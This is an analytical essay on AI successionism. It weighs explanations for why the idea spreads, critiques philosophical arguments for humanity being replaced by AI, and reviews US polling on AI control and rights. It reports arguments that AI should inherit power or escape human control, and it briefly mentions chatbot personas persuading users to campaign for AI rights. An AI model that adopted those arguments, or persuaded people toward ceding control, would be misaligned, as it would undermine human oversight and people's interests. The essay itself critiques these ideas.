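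Companies, by contrast, want assistants that seem harmless, and often instruct them to deny being conscious. Kulveit thought Anthropic's models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4, fell in between, because they would grant that succession was possible in theory but stress protecting humans. He therefore expected AI to spread successionist ideas mainly in mild forms, such as talk of "cosmic evolution", but said the overall effect was unclear.

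He gave no figures, and no known study has counted posts about replacing humanity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or among the chatbot "manifestos" that users share elsewhere. Interpreting these posts would be harder than counting them, because a person can tell an agent to write a manifesto, or write one and pretend that an agent did. Researchers would need to see the instructions before they could treat a post as evidence of how a model behaves on its own.

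Human writing and AI writing also influence each other. Davis points out that today's models learn from nearly everything on the internet, including offhand tweets, so they have probably learned from Musk's. A chatbot that calls humanity a bootloader may simply be repeating him. In an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October 2026 and summarised by 虎嗅网, Musk suggested that a superintelligence might absorb the hostility in stories where machines inevitably destroy humanity. He wanted people to write more hopeful ones, though he also said in the interview that keeping humans in control of a far more intelligent AI was not feasible. If he is right about the stories, extinction warnings could do harm in the same way as replacement rhetoric, but this is a claim about how future systems will learn, and he offered it as a possibility.

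### Kulveit's explanation

Kulveit asks why successionism might spread, whether or not it is true. He treats ideas as "memes" in the original sense of things that people copy from one another and alter in the process. Ideas can spread because they are useful, because recruiting others is part of the belief, or because social media algorithms promote them, but he concentrates on those that spread because they relieve discomfort.

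He starts with predictive processing, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. Errors can come from the outside world or from a conflict between two of a person's own beliefs, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance.

According to Kulveit, AI causes a lot of discomfort. Most people who build AI know the argument that it could be catastrophic, but they want to think of themselves as good. Becoming obsolete is a sad prospect even if nobody dies, and everyone dying is dreadful to think about. People also want to be on the winning side of history. Most have learned to think of technological progress as good, which is hard to reconcile with warnings of disaster. He expects the discomfort to be strongest among people socially close to AI development, and to grow as more powerful AI approaches.

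Discomfort makes people want ideas that remove it. The most attractive idea would let AI workers believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Kulveit says several popular beliefs partly relieve the discomfort, such as the belief that it is better for the "good guys" to build AI first, or that the risk isn't very high. Successionism is a less common solution, but he does not find it surprising.

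People can build the bootloader idea from components that already exist. Some make humanity seem less worth keeping, such as Faggella's remark about "dumb apes forever", which Kulveit quotes. Others raise the status of AI, for example by calling it our child, as Moravec did, or by comparing loyalty to humans with racism. A third group makes the outcome seem inevitable. Kulveit's example is an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. The last group celebrates strength and conquest. Kulveit finds this in Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which borrows from the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti. People combine these components in different ways and repeat the combinations that bring the most relief.

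The bootloader metaphor fits this description fairly well. It gives humanity an important role and makes what follows seem automatic, since a computer's startup involves no decision about whether to continue. But Musk showed no visible comfort when he used the same metaphor in 2014, and the relief in his later versions came from the surrounding words.

### Testing the explanation

Kulveit's main prediction is too vague to test. He writes that the question is which successionist ideology will succeed, "not if" one will emerge, but he sets no date and doesn't say how much support would count as success. Some of his other claims are easier to test. If he is right, approval of replacement should be more common inside AI companies than among similar people outside them, and it should grow as AI improves. The most successful versions of successionism should be those that AI systems also promote,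 particularly claims about AI consciousness and rights. He also hopes that knowing about the process will act as a "weak antibody" against it. Researchers could test that by explaining his theory to some people and not others, then showing both groups a successionist essay.

One commenter on the post thought Kulveit had assumed successionists were like him. In this reader's view, most of them never feel the fear or sadness, because they assume that progress is good and look no further. If so, the explanation fails at its first step. Another commenter, who was sympathetic to AI succession, said they did not work in AI and so lacked the temptations Kulveit described. This is weaker evidence against him, since several of his five sources of discomfort also affect people outside the field. But if any one of the five is enough, it is hard to imagine a successionist the theory could not explain.

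A simpler objection is that the theory is more complicated than it needs to be. One commenter noted that wanting to be a hero is a desire, not a prediction that could turn out wrong. Ordinary motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits them, might explain the same facts without any neuroscience.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued that someone could write nearly the same post about AI safety. Kulveit is an AI safety researcher, and commenters identified comforts in beliefs like his. One cited a suggestion by the economist Tyler Cowen that part of the appeal of AI risk is feeling that one has a secret and very important insight. Another wondered whether a very high estimate of the chance of doom was the comfortable belief. Someone who already expects the worst has little to fear from more bad news, and need not feel that their own failures made the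 difference.

Kulveit largely accepted this, replying to Ngo that he had similar concerns about the ideas surrounding doom and had made notes for a post about them. But he defended singling out successionism. He wrote that it does not help anyone predict events or solve practical problems, and that almost no philosophers endorse the forms he had in mind, so it is unlikely to be spreading because of good arguments. This defence only works for people who already agree with him about the arguments, since a successionist would say that the idea is spreading because it is right.

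The people who have used such language also give mixed support to the theory. Musk moved from regret to apparent approval in the same years that he became head of an AI developer, much as Kulveit would expect. Altman was also building ever more powerful AI, but his public statements moved towards keeping humans in charge. De Garis spent years trying to build an artificial brain and remained openly horrified by where he thought it would lead. Kulveit could reply that Altman has customers to reassure and that some people tolerate dissonance better than others. Both replies are plausible, but if the theory can explain opposite outcomes, neither outcome is strong evidence for it.

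### Other explanations

In a simpler account, Ball said in a Harvard lecture in October 2026 that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they feel replacement is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Ball turned the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), and noted that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

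Kulveit's theory also includes inevitability, but as one of the things people tell themselves to feel better. Ball treats it as a sincere belief that people may be unhappy about. The lab employee who told Teslo that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome fits Ball's description better than Kulveit's. The researcher at Faggella's symposium who was "okay" with human extinction does not, because he went beyond resignation. Ball was also talking mainly about machines taking control of companies and governments, so his account may explain why people accept losing power but not why a few accept dying out.

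Torres thinks the explanation is a shared ideology they call "digital eschatology", a belief about the end of the world as we know it. According to Torres, people in Silicon Valley who disagree about nearly everything else, from "doomers" to accelerationists, agree that the future will be digital and that the role of humans is to start it. The belief is older than current AI and has spread through personal connections. Larry Page recruited the futurist Ray Kurzweil to Google in 2012, and Kurzweil had earlier worked with Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone.

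This explains where the ready-made components came from and why the same ones keep turning up, which Kulveit's theory leaves rather vague. But connections between people don't prove that they believe the same thing. Torres offers no survey to support the claim that "nearly everyone" agrees, and the label covers both people who want to merge with machines and people who would let machines replace them. Shared ideology also doesn't easily explain changes of tone. Musk, for example, was already close to these circles in 2014, when he hoped that the bootloader idea was wrong.

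The idea may also spread because shocking statements attract attention. "Humanity is a bootloader" is short, insulting and easy to quote, and both admirers and opponents have reasons to share it. MOAI Studio put its version above an invitation to subscribe to a newsletter. That version was more provocative than anything Musk wrote, but hardly anyone read it. Provocation may help an idea spread once a famous person has said it, but it did not make up for MOAI Studio's lack of an audience.

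These explanations predict different things, and researchers could check most of them without access to anyone's private thoughts.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from discomfort (Kulveit) | People who are more troubled by AI, and closer to building it, later become more approving | People approve before they ever worry, or closeness to the work makes no difference |
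| Belief in inevitability (Ball) | Acceptance falls when people learn of a credible way to keep control | People who think replacement is avoidable accept it just as readily |
| Shared ideology (Torres) | Most people who approve held transhumanist views before they entered the industry | Many have no such background and came to approve at work |
| Attention | Harsher versions get more views from the same account, and approval drops when people answer anonymously | People are as approving in private as in public |

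The most useful evidence would come from following the same AI workers over time to see whether they approved of replacement before they were hired, which would favour Torres, or came to approve of it after several uneasy years in the job, which would favour Kulveit. A single survey might find that AI workers approve of replacement more than other people do, but that would fit both explanations. Musk is the only prominent person whose statements on the bootloader idea cover as much as twelve years, and he changed his job, his politics and his audience during that time, so his case can't show which explanation is right.

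## The arguments for replacement and the replies to them

The main arguments for replacement are that it is inevitable, that AI is humanity's kin, that artificial minds might have better lives, that replacement would serve a cosmic purpose, and that it is wrong to favour one's own species. These arguments could be correct even if they spread because they comfort people. In a comment under Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Richard Ngo complained that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit had put his own answers in a short appendix.

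### Inevitability

Richard Sutton set out his case in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

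Sutton concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. The successors could therefore be people with machine-enhanced minds, and nothing in the four steps implies that ordinary humans die out.

Patel accepted all four, but the first and last are open to doubt. Countries with no shared view of how to run the world still agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Stopping AI would be much harder, because industry could find substitutes for those chemicals, while superintelligence could give its owner an enormous advantage. But Sutton's argument requires agreement to be impossible, and the lack of a world government shows only that it is difficult.

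The fourth step describes relations between species quite well, since humans dominate other animals largely through intelligence. It is less convincing within a society, where the cleverest people seldom hold the most power. An AI that did what its owner wanted would add to the owner's power, not its own. But owners could still lose power through gradual disempowerment, in which competition pushes them to leave more and more decisions to their machines. With that addition, Sutton's argument is a serious reason to expect humans to lose influence, but it doesn't justify his claim that the outcome is "sure to happen".

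So far this is only a forecast. Sutton told Patel that he was trying to be realistic and to ask how we should feel about it. His own answer took "the point of view of the universe", in which dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed minds. Humans can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but designers who understand it can change it in new ways and at new speeds. He said "we should be proud" of starting this transition.

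Here the argument moves from what will happen to what should happen. None of the four steps is about pride or value, and Sutton gave no reason to think that the universe prefers designed things to those that reproduce, or that it prefers anything. Everyone alive today will die, but that doesn't mean we should hasten their deaths.

When Patel pressed him, Sutton gave a different reason, which was that he was open to change because he thought the present state of the world was "pretty bad". Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian tired of the tsar should have asked what kind of change he would get. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but he thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, and he wanted any change to be voluntary.

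That condition is hard to reconcile with the first step of Sutton's argument. If succession happens because nobody can organise a refusal, it will happen to many people whether they volunteered or not. His forecast is a good reason to prepare for a world in which humans have less power, but it isn't a reason to welcome that world.

### AI as humanity's children

One argument for replacement is roughly that AIs owe their existence to us as children do, that good parents give up control and are glad when their children outdo them, and that we should therefore let AI inherit the world. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, Moravec called the machines "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form". Sutton also compares AIs to children. In Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts Price's essay, he asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong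 thing.

In Arena, Davis gives the comparison some substance by arguing that a superintelligence built like today's models, which learn from human writing, would be a synthesis of recorded human thought. This is a real connection, but learning what people value is different from valuing it. A historian, for example, can study what the Romans wrote about gladiator fights without wanting to bring them back.

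Sutton himself weakened the kinship argument when he told Patel that "it's our choice" whether to see AIs as offspring and celebrate them, or to say they are not us and be horrified. If we have that choice, kinship can't oblige us to give them the world, because we would first need a reason to see them as kin.

Patel argued that even undoubted kinship with AI would not be enough reason to hand over power to it. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing over power to them. He thought parents shouldn't plan their children's careers but should teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel doubted it, but said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education. In his version of the comparison between AI and children,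 being a good parent to AI looks a lot like alignment.

Children also grow up among other people's children and usually take over as their parents age, whereas one company's AI could displace every family at once. Kulveit objects that successionism conflicts with most people's wish for their own children to inherit the future. Even futurists may not regard separate machines as family; according to Torres, many of them hope to become the successors themselves.

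If AIs turn out to have experiences, the comparison may still be a reason to treat them kindly, and perhaps not to control them forever, but neither would require humans to die out.

### Better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes a more careful case for replacement in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement", a 2017 paper in *Bioethics*. He assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally important way, including consciousness, love and creativity, and that we could fairly easily leave out our worst traits, such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

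He also adds what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. It holds that we should make future generations much better off whenever we can do so without giving up much ourselves, even if this changes who those future beings are.

The last clause deals with what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A country's energy policy affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a couple of centuries different policies will have produced entirely different people. Someone born into a ruined climate can't say that a better policy would have improved their life, because under that policy they would never have existed. Most of us still think it wrong to ruin the climate for our own gain. Shiller argues that if it is wrong to make the future worse for whoever lives in it, it is hard to deny that we have reason to make it better for them, whether human or artificial.

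Shiller argues that land, energy and raw materials are limited, and that artificial beings might use them to live much better lives than ours. Once that is possible, he concludes, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race". He rules out force and suicide, and suggests that each generation could be smaller than the one before, with artificial beings to keep the last humans company. He calls this the "good and decent" thing to do, but leaves open whether it is a duty and says that people may have a right to go on having children. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

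Shiller accepts that readers may treat the paper as a *reductio*, an argument whose conclusion is so unacceptable that one of its assumptions must be false. He suggests three that a sceptic might reject:

- We can create artificial minds, and can know that we have done so.
- Nothing about humans is irreplaceable.
- We owe a good deal to future generations.

He finds doubt about the first "very reasonable", but warns that anyone who relies on that doubt would have no moral objection left if science removed it.

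Shiller's assumption that people would lose little is also open to challenge. He considers whether the last generation would be lonely, but people would lose more than company if nobody followed them. Parents want grandchildren, and people who keep up a language, a religion or a line of research usually hope that others will continue it. If this counts as a heavy loss, the principle may not apply. Shiller regards attachment to our species as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. But even if it is a bias, the loss would still hurt people, so he would have to argue that the gain was big enough to justify it.

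It is also unclear how extinction would come about. If people remain free to have children, any community that kept having them would keep the species alive. Kulveit expects replacement to happen mainly through force or trickery. In reply to the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, Shiller allows that we could keep a "token number" of people in small communities. His argument therefore supports a much smaller human population better than it supports extinction.

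Shiller argues against improving humans instead of replacing them. He expects it to be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that evolution didn't design for happiness, and he notes that even perfected humans would need food and space. Kulveit thinks people are far from the limits of how wise they could become, individually and together, and should work on that before making such a large decision. Shiller may be right about which is easier, but that isn't a reason to choose before we know how far people can improve.

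Sigal Samuel argues in Vox that we can't call another species more valuable without saying to whom, because value is "always value to someone" and "we're valuable to us". Shiller could accept much of this, since his artificial beings would value their own lives too. But these beings don't exist yet, so nobody would suffer if we never made them. Shiller's best response is that the people of the 23rd century don't exist yet either, and we still think we should leave them a decent climate.

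To resist him, Samuel would need to distinguish between looking after whoever comes next and choosing a different kind of successor because it would be happier. Many people would accept that distinction, but philosophers haven't agreed on a principle that justifies it.

### What if the successors feel nothing?

The supposed gain from replacing humanity can be enormous. Torres quotes Faggella as wanting a successor with more "moral value than all of humanity". Individual AIs may not need to be better than people for there to be a gain. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) point out that if moral standing depends on sentience, the combined interests of many AI systems might outweigh ours. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) warns that this kind of reasoning is dangerous inside AI companies. He fears that utilitarians, who judge actions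 by the total well-being they produce, might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs.

These arguments depend on whether the AIs would experience anything. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that if consciousness comes with all information processing, anything clever enough to outcompete us will have it. But consciousness might arise in only a few kinds of system, so AIs could lack it. Alexander thinks that if consciousness disappeared from the universe forever, it might be "a total loss". He would also want our successors to be distinct individuals and to care about art, science and philosophy, none of which is guaranteed.

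Suppose, purely for illustration, that the human future is worth 1 unit, a future of conscious successors is worth 100, and a future of successors without experiences is worth nothing. If there is a 5% chance that the successors would have no experiences, replacing humanity now is worth 95 units on average. Waiting might allow scientists to find out first whether the successors would have experiences, but a catastrophe could meanwhile destroy both humanity and its chance to build successors.

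| Choice | No risk of catastrophe | 2% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never replace humans | 1 | 0.98 | 0.9 |
| Replace humans now | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Wait, then replace them only if the successors are conscious | 95.05 | 93.1 | 85.5 |
| Wait, and redesign the successors until they are conscious | 100 | 98 | 90 |

On these numbers, never replacing humans is better than replacing them now only if the chance that the successors feel nothing exceeds 99%. Someone who accepts the figure of 100 therefore can't reject replacement on the basis of a small doubt about the successors' consciousness alone.

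The doubt matters more to the question of when to replace humans. If waiting only lets us call off a bad replacement, it gains 0.05 units, which a 0.06% risk of catastrophe in the meantime would cancel out. If waiting also lets us correct a bad design, it is worthwhile as long as that risk is below 5%. If the chance that the successors feel nothing is 50% instead, replacing humans now is worth only 50 units, and waiting to correct the design is better as long as the risk is below 50%.

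Kulveit argues that replacement would be irreversible, and that we don't yet understand consciousness, meaning or value well enough to know what we would be destroying. If replacement turned out to be a mistake, there might be nobody left to notice or care. This is a reason to wait, but waiting helps only if scientists can eventually tell which machines are conscious, and if people are still in control when they find out.

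Some people sympathetic to succession see the risk of catastrophe as a reason to hurry. If nuclear war or an engineered disease will probably kill us anyway, they argue, it would be better for some intelligence to survive. That is a case for having AI as a backup, which doesn't require replacing people who are still alive, and the AI could itself cause the catastrophe.

The figure of 100 is the most questionable number in the example. If conscious successors would be worth no more than we are, replacing humans now is worth 0.95, compared with 1 for keeping them, so even a small doubt that the successors would be conscious is enough to favor keeping humans. Samuel would probably refuse to put both futures on one scale. The calculation also leaves out whether anyone has the right to replace humans.

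### A cosmic purpose

Davis starts from the idea that a thing can have a purpose without a designer. Finches have curved beaks because such beaks are good for cracking nuts, so the beaks are for cracking nuts. She argues that if building superintelligence is the most consequential thing humans will ever do, it could be our purpose in a similar sense.

She also explains why minds made of carbon had to come before minds made of silicon. Carbon compounds are stable at room temperature, but lightning and sunlight can break them apart, so simple molecules can combine in new ways until some start to copy themselves. Silicon is ideal for computers, but no natural process will purify it to the extreme degree needed and arrange billions of tiny switches on each chip. Evolution could therefore produce digital minds only through creatures like us, which is why she calls humans "an intermediary step".

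Davis acknowledges that having a function isn't enough to give human life meaning. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people learning that aliens had bred them as food. This would explain why humans exist, but hardly anyone would accept it as the meaning of life. Davis thinks a satisfying purpose must also be cosmic in scale, personally relevant and good. She believes superintelligence meets the first two conditions, since it could fill the universe and would carry traces of nearly everyone who has written online.

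She admits that its goodness is the "most tenuous" part of her case and treats it as a bet. She argues that a greater mind should be able to find anything in the universe that truly matters, and that if nothing does, "we did no harm by trying".

The comparison with beaks doesn't work. Curved beaks became common because finches that had them left more offspring. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so natural selection can't have favored humans for building it. Without that history of selection, "purpose" means only our largest effect. By that definition, if our largest effect turned out to be wiping out most other species, that would be our purpose.

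The bet also leaves out the possibility that human lives may matter to the people living them even if the universe has no purpose, as Samuel's view implies. In that case, a superintelligence that destroyed us would destroy something valuable and find nothing to replace it.

A mind that discovered what is good might not care about it. Davis recounts that in 1996 Yudkowsky, aged 17, declared that building superintelligence was the "Interim Meaning of Life", because a superintelligence would have a better chance than any human of discovering what is right and acting on it. He later expected it to pursue whatever goals people had given it, however pointless. Davis attributes this change to Yudkowsky's loss of belief in any ultimate meaning. But someone can believe in moral truth and still doubt that every intelligent being will follow it, since many intelligent people know what is right and don't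 do it.

In *After The Human*, Mark C. Taylor, a professor of religion at Columbia University, tells a gentler evolutionary story, in which humans and machines become so dependent on each other that what comes next is neither human nor machine. He asks why we should align superintelligence with human values when those values "are destroying the Earth". But wanting to protect the Earth is also a human value, and an AI without any human values might not share it. Taylor's most concrete example is the AI-controlled device he wears for his diabetes, which is a much better example of partnership than of succession because it keeps a human alive.

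### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

Page's accusation, "speciesist," has an argument behind it. Matthew Barnett, whose essay with two colleagues Kulveit cited as an example of claims about inevitability, gives the premises in *A reflection on the posts I have written*. He argues that future AIs will quite likely be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and that we shouldn't discriminate against them on arbitrary grounds, such as being made of silicon or coming from deep learning instead of natural selection. So anyone who wants to treat them as property, or deny them the freedom to pursue their own goals, needs a better reason than that they aren't human.

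This is a strong argument against mistreating conscious machines, but it doesn't show that they should replace us. If what a being is made of doesn't matter, humans have as good a claim to go on living as AIs do. A successionist has to add that the machines' interests are greater, which is the argument about better lives again.

Alexander argues that people can defend their lives, liberty and property without claiming to be superior to an attacker. He imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams, but he bets that "even Larry Page would support Team Human". He also thinks it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Alexander would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that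 didn't want to use force.

His example is less helpful if nobody attacks, as when people gradually have fewer children and AIs fill the space they leave. Nina Panickssery's answer in *Why I am not a successionist* covers this case too. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans, but she opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits.

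Shiller would say that racists also prefer their own kind. But most people distinguish between giving extra care to one's own family and harming someone else's. Wanting humanity to continue is closer to caring for one's family, at least while it only means declining to create a replacement. The preference would be harder to defend if keeping humans in charge meant mistreating conscious AIs that already existed.

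The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, treats keeping the future recognisably human as a moral axiom. His reason is that the further a civilisation moves from people like us, the less we can judge whether it is good. For example, he asks what murder would mean to a digital mind that could make endless copies of itself. His argument is a good reason to distrust anyone confident that an alien future would be better. It is a weaker reason to rule such futures out, because people in the past would have found much of modern life unrecognisable, including some changes we now regard as moral progress.

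### Succession by consent

Sutton wants change to be voluntary, Shiller rules out force, and Alexander would object least to successors that didn't use it. Even Kulveit allows that a wiser humanity might one day choose some form of handover. These positions suggest a milder successionism, in which people get to know AIs over several decades and some decide they would rather have an AI than a biological child as their heir. They would act out of ordinary affection, without anyone needing to prove that machines had more cosmic value.

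The claim that some kind of succession might eventually be good is much easier to defend than the claim that humanity should make way for whatever AI companies build first. Kulveit complains that successionists often defend the first claim and then write as if it showed that the kind of succession we are likely to get is good. Alexander shares the concern, and says that the AIs he would be comfortable leaving the future to "won't appear by default".

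Opponents of replacement also have to decide which changes to humans they would accept. Samuel points out that humans have always changed, and that farming altered our diet enough to reshape our jaws. She thinks traditional humanism has no good answer to how much further humans should change. If a ban on all change is unrealistic, the important questions are who decides and how freely they can choose.

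Consent may be hard to obtain honestly. The chatbot personas that Kulveit describes have already persuaded some users to campaign for AI rights. More capable systems will presumably be more persuasive, whether or not they are wiser, so many people might vote for succession only because the AIs had argued well. Kulveit also doubts that people alive today have the right to choose extinction for everyone who might come later. A decision to wait binds later generations much less, because they can reverse it.

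Those who say no would also need land, energy and an income to sustain that choice, in an economy where AIs could outcompete them for all three. After a few generations there might be very few of them left, even if nobody had used force.

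## What opinion polls show

Most Americans dislike the idea of a future run by AI, even one in which people survive and live comfortably. The most direct evidence comes from a November 2026 survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which asked slightly more than 2,000 US adults about futures that AI developers describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reported these results:

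| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Legal rights for AI | 72% opposed them |
| Humans making all major decisions | 68% wanted this |
| A future run by AI | 67% viewed it negatively |
| A world without work | 65% opposed it, 20% welcomed it, 15% were unsure |
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% rejected it |
| A button that would stop AI from advancing | 58% would push it |
| Superintelligent AI agents | 45% wanted none to exist |

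None of these futures involves AI killing everyone. Supporters of a handover hope for roughly the safe and prosperous world under AI control, so they would have to change many minds before they could say that humanity had chosen it. A world without work was especially unpopular. Teslo notes that it is about as popular as an American takeover of Greenland, which 23% favoured in a Pew Research Center poll.

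Of the respondents, 59% rejected living under superintelligence, while 45% wanted no superintelligent agents anywhere. People may object more to being ruled by such machines than to sharing a world with them, although the two questions may have offered different answer options.

### Sampling error and question wording

These majorities are very unlikely to be due to chance alone. For a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of taking part, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. If p is 0.5 and n is 2,000, the margin is 2.2 percentage points. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of the same size for the Future of Life Institute, gives the same figure. So if 58% of the sample would push the button, the share among all adults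 is probably between 56% and 60%.

The real margin of error is somewhat larger, because Blue Rose usually recruits people through online panels and weights their answers, counting some people more heavily so that the sample resembles the population. In Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025), for example, Blue Rose adjusted the results to represent registered voters. Weighting makes a sample less informative than an unweighted one of the same size. If 2,000 weighted answers were only as informative as 1,300 unweighted ones, the margin would rise to 2.7 points. Weighting also can't correct for every difference between people who join online panels and people who don't.

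But question wording can matter far more than any of this. Morris (2026) reports in *How you word a poll question can have a large impact* that 76% of Americans support a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants, while only 45% support "amnesty" for essentially the same people. That 31-point gap is 14 times the margin of error for a sample of 2,000.

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, an earlier Blue Rose Research presentation from March 2026, contains a similar example. One slide shows two questions about optimism. Asked about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, 18% of respondents were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. Asked about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. A journalist could cite the first result to report that pessimists outnumber optimists by about two to one, or the second to report that the country is almost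 evenly split.

Mentioning AI in a question may change the answer. In the same presentation, 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year, but 56% were concerned about losing one in that time because of AI. Losing a job to AI can't be more likely than losing a job for any reason, so the word "AI" probably made people more worried.

Teslo's summary of the November poll paraphrases the questions, and some of the paraphrases could mean different things. A "world without work" might suggest leisure or mass poverty to different people. Someone who wants humans to make "all major decisions" may still be happy for AI to advise them. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general direction of the answers.

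### ITIF's criticism of Blue Rose

Around April 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) published *Polling as Propaganda*, a fierce response that called Blue Rose's March presentation a Democratic Party messaging document. ITIF is a Washington think tank that promotes innovation and receives some of its funding from technology companies, so it isn't a neutral judge.

ITIF is right about the firm's politics. Blue Rose Research describes its staff as "passionate and progressive" and says its name refers to turning red America blue. The presentation ends with a test of a political advertisement. This is a reason to ask which questions the firm chose to publish, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

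ITIF also has a good case against some of the questions. In one, people had to choose between helping workers, even if that limited tech companies' profits, and helping tech companies innovate, even if that eliminated jobs. They chose helping workers by 58% to 20%. As ITIF says, the question leaves out the possibility that new technology could raise living standards for nearly everyone.

ITIF's complaint about selective presentation is weaker. In a January survey of 8,559 people, 69% thought that AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. ITIF says Blue Rose led with that number and buried the even split between optimists and pessimists. But both results are on the same slide, under a heading that begins "Americans aren't wholly anti-AI", and the presentation's opening summary mentions neither. ITIF also says that the poll primed people with talk of an economy rigged for the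 elite. Most of the language it quotes comes from the summary, which Blue Rose wrote for readers of the presentation, and nothing there suggests that respondents saw it.

The 69% and the even split are also compatible, since someone can be hopeful about medical AI and still think superintelligence would be a disaster. ITIF dismisses the question about superintelligence as "a science-fiction hypothetical". People's views about something they have never encountered are probably less settled than their views about chatbots. But developers say they are trying to build superintelligence, and pollsters can't find out how the public feels about replacement without asking about machines that could replace people.

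ITIF wrote months before the November poll. Its point about partisanship applies only partly to that poll. The same firm ran both surveys, but questions about machine rule and legal rights for AI do not obviously favor either party. ITIF's point about forced choices applies best to the button question, because someone who wants AI to advance more slowly must choose between stopping it completely and letting it continue as it is.

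### What other pollsters found

Other surveys support Blue Rose's finding that people want humans in charge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, published in September 2026, is based on a July survey of 5,154 adults. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. About half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) wanted AI kept out altogether. These answers are more convincing than opinions about distant futures because people know how they feel about decisions such as loan applications without having to imagine an unfamiliar society.

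YouGov (2026) found something similar in the spring, when 23% of US citizens trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions and 64% trusted it little or not at all. However, the Rutgers and YouGov surveys also used online samples, so all three could be biased in the same way by who signs up for such surveys.

The best evidence on public support for AI legal rights comes from the Sentience Institute, a think tank that has tracked American attitudes to sentient machines since 2021. It wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, so it might have hoped for more support than it found. *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports that only 31% of respondents in the latest survey supported legal rights for AI, and 85% wanted sentient AI to be subservient to humans. Yet 63% said AI deserves to be treated with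 respect. Many people evidently see no contradiction between treating machines well and keeping them under human control, though successionists would call that control prejudice.

Other polls found more support for slowing AI down than for stopping it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave people four options. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found the same preference among Americans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% held that view. So a majority wants AI to develop more slowly, but the 58% who would push Blue Rose's stop button probably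 include many who would rather slow AI down.

Opposition to a world without work may also depend on who would own the machines. Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans about a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti concludes from the answers that people want the gains from AI to be shared broadly and equally. Some of the 65% who rejected such a world may have pictured having neither a job nor a share of what the machines produced.

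### Fear that AI will destroy humanity

Yahoo and YouGov polled 1,770 adults in October 2025. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", and 63% said the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control.

But 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, while 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced to control. At least 24% must therefore have said both. Some of them may have imagined a dangerous machine that wasn't especially clever. Others may have ticked "somewhat likely" for anything that seemed possible. So the 53% figure doesn't show that a majority expect to die.

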